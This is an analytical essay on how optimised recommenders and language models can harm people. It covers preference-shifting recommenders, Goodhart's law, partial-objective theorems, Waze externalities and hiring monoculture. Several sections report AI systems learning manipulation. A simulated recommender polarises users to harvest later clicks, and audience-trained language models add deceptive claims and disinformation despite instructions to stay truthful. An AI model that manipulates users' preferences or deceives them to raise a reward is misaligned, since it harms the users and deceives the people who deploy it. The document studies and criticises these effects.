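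It is less clear that anybody in such a company intends the shift. Ward and colleagues discuss a philosophers' example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over that pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, the managers who keep the mistaken version intend to retain users, but they don't know that it does so by changing what users want. The company and its rankers together still steer users towards that change, although nobody there has thought of it. They pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, because the mistaken version would lose its advantage if B stopped changing people.

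If the change is harmful, this case passes the cause test about as clearly as any case could. It stops passing once an analyst finds out why the version wins, because keeping the version after that would make the harm human-driven.

### Simulations of recommenders that plan

The arithmetic of A and B shows that an incentive can exist, but a learning algorithm may still fail to find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) test whether an algorithm finds it in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its policy differs anywhere from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, applied to one kind of effect.

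Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes thirty recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 0.40 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.10 chance of clicking on any other. Each time a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts goes up, to a maximum of 0.75. This rule is a simplified version of a research finding that seeing a lot of opposing content on social media can make people more partisan. The recommender is not given the rule and has to learn from clicks.

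It learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The strategy can increase total clicks from the strong left user. Showing seven or eight right-wing posts loses about two clicks, but if those posts raise the user to the maximum, the last fifteen posts get about eleven clicks instead of six.

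The centrist user served as a rough control, because the recommender could not polarise that user and showed what the user already preferred. The polarising strategy also generalised to four users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

The gain was small, however. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude rule that picks sources at random for ten posts and then sticks with the most successful one, and the rule earned similar rewards. Even so, the recommender settled on the polarising policy each time they retrained it. In this simulated world, a company could apparently have forbidden that policy with little loss of reward, but it couldn't have relied on the gain being too small for the recommender to adopt it.

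Carroll and colleagues compared a long-horizon recommender with a one-step version among simulated users who drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. Both recommenders pushed users towards these tastes, but the long-horizon one pushed much harder. Carroll and colleagues then rescored the items users had chosen, first by the users' initial preferences and then by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random items.

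| | Scored by preferences at the time | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement, the usual measure, by almost a third, but the recommender's choices had slightly negative value when judged by what users had originally wanted. The penalty fixed most of this but cut engagement by 30%, to below the level of the plain one-step ranker. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would agree. They also say that they chose the set-up so that a planning system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings are like this.

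Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to judging a recommender by how much it shifts users' preferences, because some people are glad to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that brought about this change would be helpful, yet a penalty on shifts would count against it. Ashton and Franklin propose that the system learn which preferences users want to have. They admit that a recommender could get round this by changing those second-order preferences too.

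### Evidence from real users

Both simulations contain users whom a recommender can profitably change, so neither can show how common such users are. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in recommendation. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

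Whether a recommender pursues a goal would be hard to measure from outside. Field experiments can show that a feed changed people, but a one-step ranker, which optimises only for the immediate response, may also change people as a side effect. The finding that X amplified posts that conflicted with volunteers' stated values is consistent with either kind of system. Better evidence of steering would be a recommender that repeatedly gives up clicks early on and recovers them later, as the simulated one did with right-wing posts. Even this pattern could mislead, because recommenders also show unpromising items to learn about a new user.

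The same question applies to chatbots, since developers train them on user ratings. Krueger and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback can improve its results by changing what people like instead of serving them better. A chatbot has more ways to do this than a ranker, because it writes its own material.

The experimental evidence is recent and indirect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which chat agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The study is stronger than a simulation in that the users were real, but the changes were short-term and the experiment gave the agents their hidden aim. It therefore supports the claim that a chatbot with such an aim can shift beliefs, but is weak evidence that training on ratings would produce the aim.

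### Manipulation without a manipulator

If a deployed system turned out to change its users as B does, many people would call that manipulation, though the word normally suggests a manipulator with a plan.

Ashton and Franklin describe a disagreement over whether manipulation must be hidden from its target. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it must. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar do not, and Ashton and Franklin side with them, because someone can know about a technique, understand how it works and still succumb to it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. The criterion is awkward to apply to recommenders. X, for example, has published its ranking weights, but a user who has read them all still does not know which posts are changing his tastes.

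The philosopher Michael Klenk emphasises carelessness. In his view, manipulators use whatever influence works and don't care whether it gives the other person good reasons. This fits optimisation for clicks well, since a click score doesn't measure whether people were given good reasons. But the account may be too broad, because it also covers a one-step ranker that shows someone a good joke, and few people would call that manipulation.

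*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll also co-wrote, separates four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system that can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards usually depend on what people do. Intent is harder to define. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* quotes a definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't have to reason as a human does. The requirement is meant to limit the definition to systems that influence people in a systematic pattern rather than by chance.

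The long-horizon recommender meets this definition, since its training weighs the first visit against later ones. The one-step ranker does not meet it for lasting changes. The company that tests versions for retention is harder to classify, because it produces a systematic pattern although nothing in it plans the change. The definition allows only for chance and for reasoning or planning, but selection can produce a pattern without any of these. For someone whose tastes have shifted against their wishes, the pattern surely matters more than whether the change was planned, because it means the same thing will keep happening to other people.

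Whether a law applies may still depend on someone's purpose. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, the European ban on manipulative techniques covers those that someone uses "purposefully". An investigator who looks for a purpose in the company that tests its rankers may find only a retention target and a list of test results.

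## How optimising a partial measure causes harm

A retention target can lead a company to harm its users even if its feed never changes what they want. Retention is a partial measure because it records whether people come back, but not whether they slept well or learned anything true. Software that raises a partial measure may improve or worsen what the measure leaves out, depending partly on how strongly it optimises the measure.

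### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. He was discussing monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

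In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus luck, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Posts that score 4 then have an average true value of only 2. This is lower than their score, but a ranker still does better by picking them than by picking posts that score 2, whose average true value is 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

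The *extremal* variant is more dangerous. It occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in a gale that exceeds its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolating within known data and extrapolating beyond it. It adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

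In the *causal* variant, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything, and a platform could get more replies by putting the reply button where people hit it by mistake. In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A milder case may be TikTok, where videos under fifteen seconds still dominated after the app dropped its limit on length. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests this may be because the ranking rewards videos that people watch to the end, which they do more often with short ones.

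El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. If extreme differences are fairly common, a ranker that searches millions of posts for the highest score will tend to find a post whose score comes from such a difference rather than from its quality.

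### Ten units of effort

A small example shows how optimising the same proxy can first help readers and then harm them. Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between its feed's accuracy, *a*, and arousal, *r* (how strongly the posts stir people's emotions). The feed's true value to readers is √a + √r, so each further unit of either quality adds less than the one before. Some arousal is good because readers often abandon dull articles. The company can measure only the replies that arousal produces, so it uses √r as its proxy.

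| Arousal *r* | Accuracy *a* | Proxy √r | True value √a + √r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from 2 to 5 raises both the proxy and the true value. Accuracy is still high at that stage, so readers lose less from its decline than they gain from livelier posts. After 5 they lose more than they gain, and after 8 they are worse off than at the start. The last unit raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

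A weak optimiser that could only raise arousal from 2 to 5 would have helped readers. A stronger one with the same objective would continue to 10. An engineer who had studied only feeds with an arousal of 4 or less would have seen arousal and value always rise together, so this is also a case of the extremal variant. If the feed had started at 5, even weak optimisation would have done harm.

### What the theorem proves

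In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about this kind of harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes. The machine then gradually raises the objective towards the highest value it can reach, and nobody intervenes.

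The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If accuracy, which the objective omits, were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the objective by giving up a little accuracy and putting the freed effort into arousal, so the state would not be final. The objective doesn't have to penalise accuracy for this to happen.

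The lowest true value may be tolerable. In the effort example, accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the true value cannot fall below 3.16. The main theorem shows that the true value can fall without limit when two conditions hold.

For optimisation to cause harm, the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose accuracy can go below zero, because a feed can mislead people. Each unit below zero frees one unit of effort for arousal and reduces the value to readers by one unit. With *a* at −10 and *r* at 20, the true value is −10 + 4.47 = −5.53. With *a* at −90 and *r* at 100, the true value is −80, while the proxy has risen to 10.

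The other condition is a technical one called compactness. Roughly, it requires that states of the world become either impossible or undesirable when pushed too far in any direction. Diminishing returns usually ensure this. The condition fails if accuracy and arousal are perfect substitutes, with a true value of *a* + *r*. Readers then gain in arousal exactly what they lose in accuracy, so the true value stays at 10 however far the machine trades one for the other.

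Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose a chronological feed starts with illustrative values of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The company optimises revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The total rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.14 when the two measured ones reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. A company that optimised only diversity and well-being would also end at 14.14, with no revenue.

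### Where the guarantee lapses

The theorem describes where a process ends, but it does not show how fast the process gets there or that real recommenders ruin their users. The process may stop early because the optimiser is weak, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason.

The guarantee also no longer holds if people revise the objective as the machine works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising the attributes that matter most at the moment brings real improvement for small changes from the current state, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources. When arousal is 2, raising it is right. Someone who checks the feed after every unit can stop at 5, but if the software moves eight units between checks, arousal is already 10 by the first check. Revising the objective therefore works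 only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing the objective.

Another remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything that the objective leaves out. If the feed uses six units for accuracy and two for arousal, the machine can safely use the two idle units, but if all ten are in use, it can do nothing. This remedy is difficult in practice because somebody has to know what to protect, and the list of things people care about is long and partly unknown.

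Including everything that matters in the objective may not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an objective can fail badly if it gives even a small reward for a means to the goal. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100 points but the next chance comes only a hundred steps later, while waiting at the door earns 5 points a step. An optimiser that maximises its average score will wait at the door forever, even though reaching the goal carries by far the largest reward.

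Companies do revise their proxies. Before 2012, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous, and YouTube switched to expected watch time. Facebook made a comparable change in 2018, when it began ranking posts for "Meaningful Social Interactions". The name describes a goal, but according to the essay the formula was a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. A post about immigration that starts a bitter quarrel can therefore rank higher because it attracts many comments.

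So Facebook had replaced one partial measure with another. In the four-attribute model, a company that adds engagement quality to revenue still ends up below its starting point, because its measure omits diversity and well-being. We can't tell from the formula whether Facebook's feed got worse. To find out, we would have to compare similar users under the old and new rankings at the same time, since American politics and people's posting habits were also changing.

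### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this sort for Twitter, though between a ranked feed and an unranked one, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The users then rated the posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

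The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely posts in the chronological feed varied.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
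| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Users rated ranked posts slightly higher than chronological ones overall, but they rated ranked political posts lower, and anger rose most for politics. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of −0.18 would put the average ranked political post at about the 43rd percentile of the chronological ones. That shortfall is modest, but Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political posts the proxy conflicted with users' stated preference.

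Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness after reading the ranked posts. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention. The finding resembles the effort example, in which the proxy tracks any kind of arousal.

The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by what the user said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it removed posts from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What users say they want is also a partial measure, and optimising it could keep opposing views out of their feeds. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of this.

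The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. If it had already brought angrier writers into the chronological feed, the measured difference understates the ranking's effect. However, the change in readers' feelings was immediate, and Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

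### Language models that compete for an audience

A ranker can only choose among existing posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied software that writes the messages itself and learns from the audience's response. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate an audience of twenty people with different personas, who each read two competing messages and chose one.

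One method trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with their sources and flagged misleading ones.

In the summary figures, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. No real purchases were made. The sales and engagement gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of them. Interpreting the figures also depends on the baselines.

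| Task and model | Training | Contests won | Share of misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Preferred messages | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Preferred messages | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

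The 6.3% gain and the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation come from different training runs. The run that won 56.3% of its contests raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, and even the 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The disinformation result is more serious, at about 31 more false posts in a thousand. But Llama also became more popular on that task while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so greater popularity did not always come with more deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in popularity.

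El and Zou measured five types of harm, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in eighteen of the twenty combinations of model, training method and type of harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Only Llama's social media disinformation decreased, and it did so under both training methods. In one pitch, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. In one post, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The theorem gives a reason to expect this. The audience compared the messages with each other, not with the facts, so accuracy affected the outcome only if it happened to make a message more appealing.

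Simulated readers are a weak substitute for customers, who can return a watch case and leave a bad review. El and Zou ran one check with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is evidence that training made pitches more appealing for one model on one task. It doesn't show that real audiences would reward false news, or that a seller would still profit after complaints.

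False advertising is an old kind of harm, so it fails the harm test. The cause test shows a difference, because a dishonest copywriter knows that the case isn't silicone, whereas here the people in charge had asked for the truth and the training still produced the lie. A seller who trains a model this way without checking its output could deceive customers without wanting or foreseeing it. Published results like these, however, make it harder for a seller to claim that nobody could have foreseen the deception.

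### People outside the objective

The customers in these examples have some influence on the measure, since they can stop clicking or buying, but other people have none. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a *negative externality*, and *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) uses the idea to analyse route-planning apps.

Leonia is a small town in New Jersey beside one of the bridges into New York City. When the highway was busy, the app Waze sent drivers through the town, and its streets filled up at rush hour. Waze looks for the fastest route for its users and doesn't count the time that other people lose. Suppose 200 drivers save two minutes each by cutting through, and 300 residents who don't use the app lose three minutes each because of the extra traffic. By the app's measure, this is a gain of 400 minutes, although drivers and residents together have lost 500.

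Leonia briefly closed its streets to outside traffic, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues therefore calculated how far the town could prevent diversions by slowing its own roads with measures such as speed bumps. They assumed that Waze diverts drivers whenever the route through town is quicker than the highway. In their model, diversions begin when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. Adding up to 25% to the travel time on each stretch of the town's roads would prevent diversions until the highway slowed to 26 miles an hour, and adding up to 75% would prevent them until it slowed to 19. These figures are estimates from map data, not measurements of real traffic. Slowing the roads would also make residents' own journeys slower.

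The injury fails the harm test, because drivers with local knowledge have always used back streets. It more plausibly passes the cause test, since an engineer can write software that sends heavy traffic through Leonia without having heard of the town. It also partly passes the remedy test, because residents can't refuse a service they don't use, although they can still complain and the town can still build speed bumps.

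Better knowledge would help only up to a point. Kulynych and colleagues show that, for a certain class of objectives, the loss to society grows roughly with the square of a small error in the company's estimate of social benefit, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. But they doubt that Waze could afford to take account of every street even if it knew all the residents' needs.

Feeds also affect people who never see them. Chang (2026) notes in *Architectural Wisdom* that engagement objectives leave out the welfare of non-users affected by misinformation and polarisation. For example, an infant who catches measles from an unvaccinated child can be harmed by misinformation without using any platform. The re-ranked Twitter feed also left out the welfare of people other than the reader. It spared readers attacks on their own side but not attacks on their opponents, and the people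 being attacked had no say in the ranking.

### Predictable behaviour and users' goals

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) attributes many of these harms to *functional misalignment*, a systematic mismatch between the behaviour that algorithms learn to predict and the goals that the predictions should serve. These harms arise while the software works as designed, and nobody has to intend them.

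Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained on behaviour mostly learns the reactions. The content it then shows people shapes their next reactions, which become its next training data. Across millions of users, she argues, these loops produce effects such as polarisation that nobody would see by studying one person. She applies the same account to eating disorders. Images of ideal bodies attract envious attention, and the system records that attention and shows more such images.

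This is a conceptual paper with no new data, so its account depends on evidence from other studies. The Twitter study supports the claim about quick reactions only for political posts, because users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. If hostility to opponents were only a reflex, re-ranking posts by what users said they wanted should have reduced attacks on the other side, but it hardly did. Some of the apparent gap between users' reactions and their goals may therefore be a gap between their goals and other people's interests.

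Lerman cites MusicLab as evidence of feedback loops. In this experiment, people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few became hugely popular, but different songs won in identical trials, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. This is good evidence that a ranking can magnify small early differences. But the site only sorted songs by popularity, as a printed bestseller list does, and didn't predict anyone's behaviour.

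The large social effects have the weakest support. Lerman accepts that social media is associated with poor mental health but that researchers still debate whether it is a cause. She also lists the amplification of extreme viewpoints as an effect. However, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises an experiment on about two million Twitter users in which the ranking showed no sign of amplifying extreme groups, though it did favour right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

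A fair test of Lerman's account would compare rankers that differ only in how well they predict engagement. If she is right, users should say they value their feeds less as the predictions improve, at least after the easy improvements have been made. If users instead kept preferring feeds from the more accurate rankers, the mismatch would be confined to particular subjects, such as politics, and a company could correct it there without giving up engagement on other subjects.

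## Scale, speed and shared errors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about partial objectives involves one machine and one person, but a platform's ranker serves hundreds of millions of people. Critics often say that this scale makes its harms different from those caused by an editor or a clerk. "Scale" can mean how many people a system reaches, how uniformly it treats them, how fast it acts, or how little each act costs, and these meanings are relevant to different tests.

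### Reach and cost

A harm does not pass any of the four tests just because it reaches more people. If a newspaper misleads one reader in a hundred, doubling its circulation doubles the number of misled readers, but the injury, its cause and its pattern stay the same.

However, reach can weaken the remedies for a rare harm. Suppose a feed gives one user in 100,000 an eating disorder each year. Among a billion users that makes 10,000 cases, but a doctor with 2,000 patients would see one about every fifty years. If another ten people in 100,000 develop the disorder each year for other reasons, there will be 110,000 new patients, each knowing only that there is a one-in-eleven chance the feed was responsible. Even a comparison of a million users with a million non-users would find about 110 cases against 100, a gap that chance alone often produces. People can't blame a company for an injury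 they can't trace to it, so this harm partly passes the remedy test, although air pollution raises the same difficulty without software.

Low cost per act matters for the cause test because a company that pays almost nothing for each decision doesn't need a person to look at it. It also matters for the remedy test. Suppose a benefits office recovers $300 from each successful fraud accusation and doesn't pay for the hearings. If a clerk spends $30 worth of time on each accusation, the office loses money unless at least one in ten succeeds. If a program makes accusations for a cent each, the office breaks even when one in 30,000 succeeds. The cost of the clerk's time unintentionally protected innocent claimants. The program removes that protection, and defending themselves still costs claimants as much as before.

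### When errors coincide

Uniformity matters for the distribution test because shared errors concentrate harm on fewer people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model and so make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. The average applicant gets one wrongful rejection in both cases, but independent errors spread the rejections across about 65% of applicants, while the shared model gives ten each to the same 10%.

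Errors can also happen at the same time, as in the benefit offices example. With a 10% error rate, 10,000 decisions produce 1,000 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so the total will nearly always lie between 900 and 1,100. If the decisions are either all correct or all wrong, the total is 10,000 one time in ten and otherwise zero, and the standard deviation is 3,000. Between these extremes, correlation multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of decisions and ρ is the correlation between any two errors. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 30 to about 300.

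A shared model can concentrate harm on the same people without making the total harm vary widely. If 1,000 people each apply to ten employers that use the same model, there are 10,000 decisions. If the model has a 10% chance of misjudging each person, independently of the others, about 100 people will be misjudged by all ten employers. The total number of wrong decisions will have a standard deviation of only about 95. For the total to vary by thousands, a single fault, such as a bad update, has to affect everybody's case at once.

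### A better program and worse hiring

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can make decisions worse even in normal times, contrary to the common assumption that it improves decisions in normal times in exchange for the risk of a shared disaster.

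In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator, who works independently of the other firm's, or a program that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. The best candidate is worth 10 to the firm that hires her, and the others are worth 4 each. A human evaluator overlooks the best candidate and ranks her last 20% of the time, and the program does so 10% of the time. If each firm uses its own human evaluator and the two err independently, both overlook her 4% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. If both firms use the program, neither hires her 10% of the time. Together, the two hires are worth 13.76 on average with human evaluators and 13.40 with the program, although the program makes half as many mistakes.

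The firms will adopt it anyway, as their chances of hiring the outstanding candidate show:

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its evaluator | 48% | 44% |
| This firm uses the program | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each has a 45% chance instead of 48%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

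"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate program that two competing firms will both choose to use, even though their hires would be better on average if both relied on human judgement. The proof assumes two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must still be better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

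The proof starts with a program exactly as accurate as a human. A firm whose competitor uses this program would rather have its own ranking, because if they share one, whoever hires second may have to take the second candidate on the list. This preference weakens as the program improves, and disappears at some accuracy above the human level. In the example, it disappears when the program overlooks the outstanding candidate 11% of the time. If the program is slightly better than that, both firms adopt it, but both would be better off if neither had, because each now faces a stronger competitor.

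The paradox holds only in a middle range. If the program overlooked her less than 4% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. The loss in this example is also small, under 3% of the value of the two hires.

### Rejection by everyone

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the loss to employers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure how often every decision-maker fails the same applicants. They divide the share of people this happens to by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead both to reject the same 1%. If both wrongly reject the same 3%, the ratio is 3.

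A high ratio doesn't prove that the employers share anything, because some applicants are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the applicants have unusual careers, and independent employers wrongly reject 18% of them but only 2% of the rest. Each employer wrongly rejects 10% of applicants overall, and any two both wrongly reject 1.64%, more than the 1% expected if all applicants were equally hard to judge. Varying what the systems share provides better evidence. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably made failures fall on the same people. Results for *foundation models*, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed and depended on the method of adaptation.

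Human hiring managers also share prejudices, but not to the same extent. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant treated unfairly by one firm had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment elsewhere. They also report that more than 700 companies used the same hiring software vendor, HireVue, though vendors may adapt their products to each client.

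People whom everyone rejects have been harmed, but they may not have been wronged. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is not usually a wrong in itself. If one employer's software rejects a woman because it misreads the layout of her CV, that is bad luck, and the next employer's software may read it correctly. The arbitrariness becomes a moral concern when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, excludes her from a broad range of opportunities. This holds even if the people excluded have no race or gender in common.

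*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses later work in which Creel argues that excluded people could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer. She suggests that each firm add some randomness to its screening. For example, if each of the ten employers interviewed a random fifth of the people the shared model rejects, only about 11% of those people would get no interview. The employers would have to conduct extra interviews, many with unqualified applicants.

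### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan, who also co-wrote the hiring model, and Hedden think monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In response to the exclusion objection, they argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When one firm hires the person at the top of a shared list, the runner-up becomes the top candidate for the next firm. The contrast between one in ten and one in ten billion depends on each employer hiring everyone who meets a fixed standard, which would mean more jobs in total when employers choose independently.

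Critics may answer that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than all ninety are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate can miss out without being ranked last by any algorithm. A candidate ranked second by all ninety algorithms will be jobless if each algorithm ranks a different person first and the firms hire those people. Monoculture would certainly exclude a group if every available algorithm put some group at the bottom. If none did, monoculture could not exclude a whole group of ten, but separate algorithms still could.

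They also consider whether people's chances are fair. A fixed shared ranking gives each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, while separate algorithms may give most people something in between. But if two candidates deserved chances of 0.9 and 0.1, then 1 and 0 would be closer to that ideal than 0.5 each. They respond to the worry that the same people would be jobless every year by arguing that any decent algorithm takes new qualifications and recent performance into account.

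These replies work for jobs, loans and college places, which are limited in number and can each go to only one person. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could exclude more people where this is not so, as with film awards, because every jury can choose the same actor. Harmful decisions can also lack these limits. When Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused a claimant of fraud, no other claimant gained as a result. There is also no fixed number of false stories that feeds can show, so the original arithmetic still applies in such cases.

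The agency objection has two opposite forms. One is that monoculture gives people too little control, because someone who improves her application after a rejection will get the same verdict again. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would take account of her improvement. They add that separate algorithms reward people for sending more applications, which is easier for wealthier people. The other form is that monoculture gives people too much control, because everybody can game the same algorithm. But with many algorithms, a candidate may still do best by gaming one firm's, and averaging several scores into one would make gaming less worthwhile than real improvement.

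Hedden and Raghavan find the informational objection stronger. Independent algorithms together bring more evidence to a set of decisions, as the two evaluators did in the hiring example. They also explore more. Suppose the better of two restaurants gets a few unlucky reviews. If everybody uses one app that always recommends the restaurant with the higher average, nobody goes back to the better one, so no new reviews correct the mistake. If five apps keep separate reviews and each has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that all five make it is 1 in 100,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a group with shared information is more likely than separate groups to misidentify the better option.

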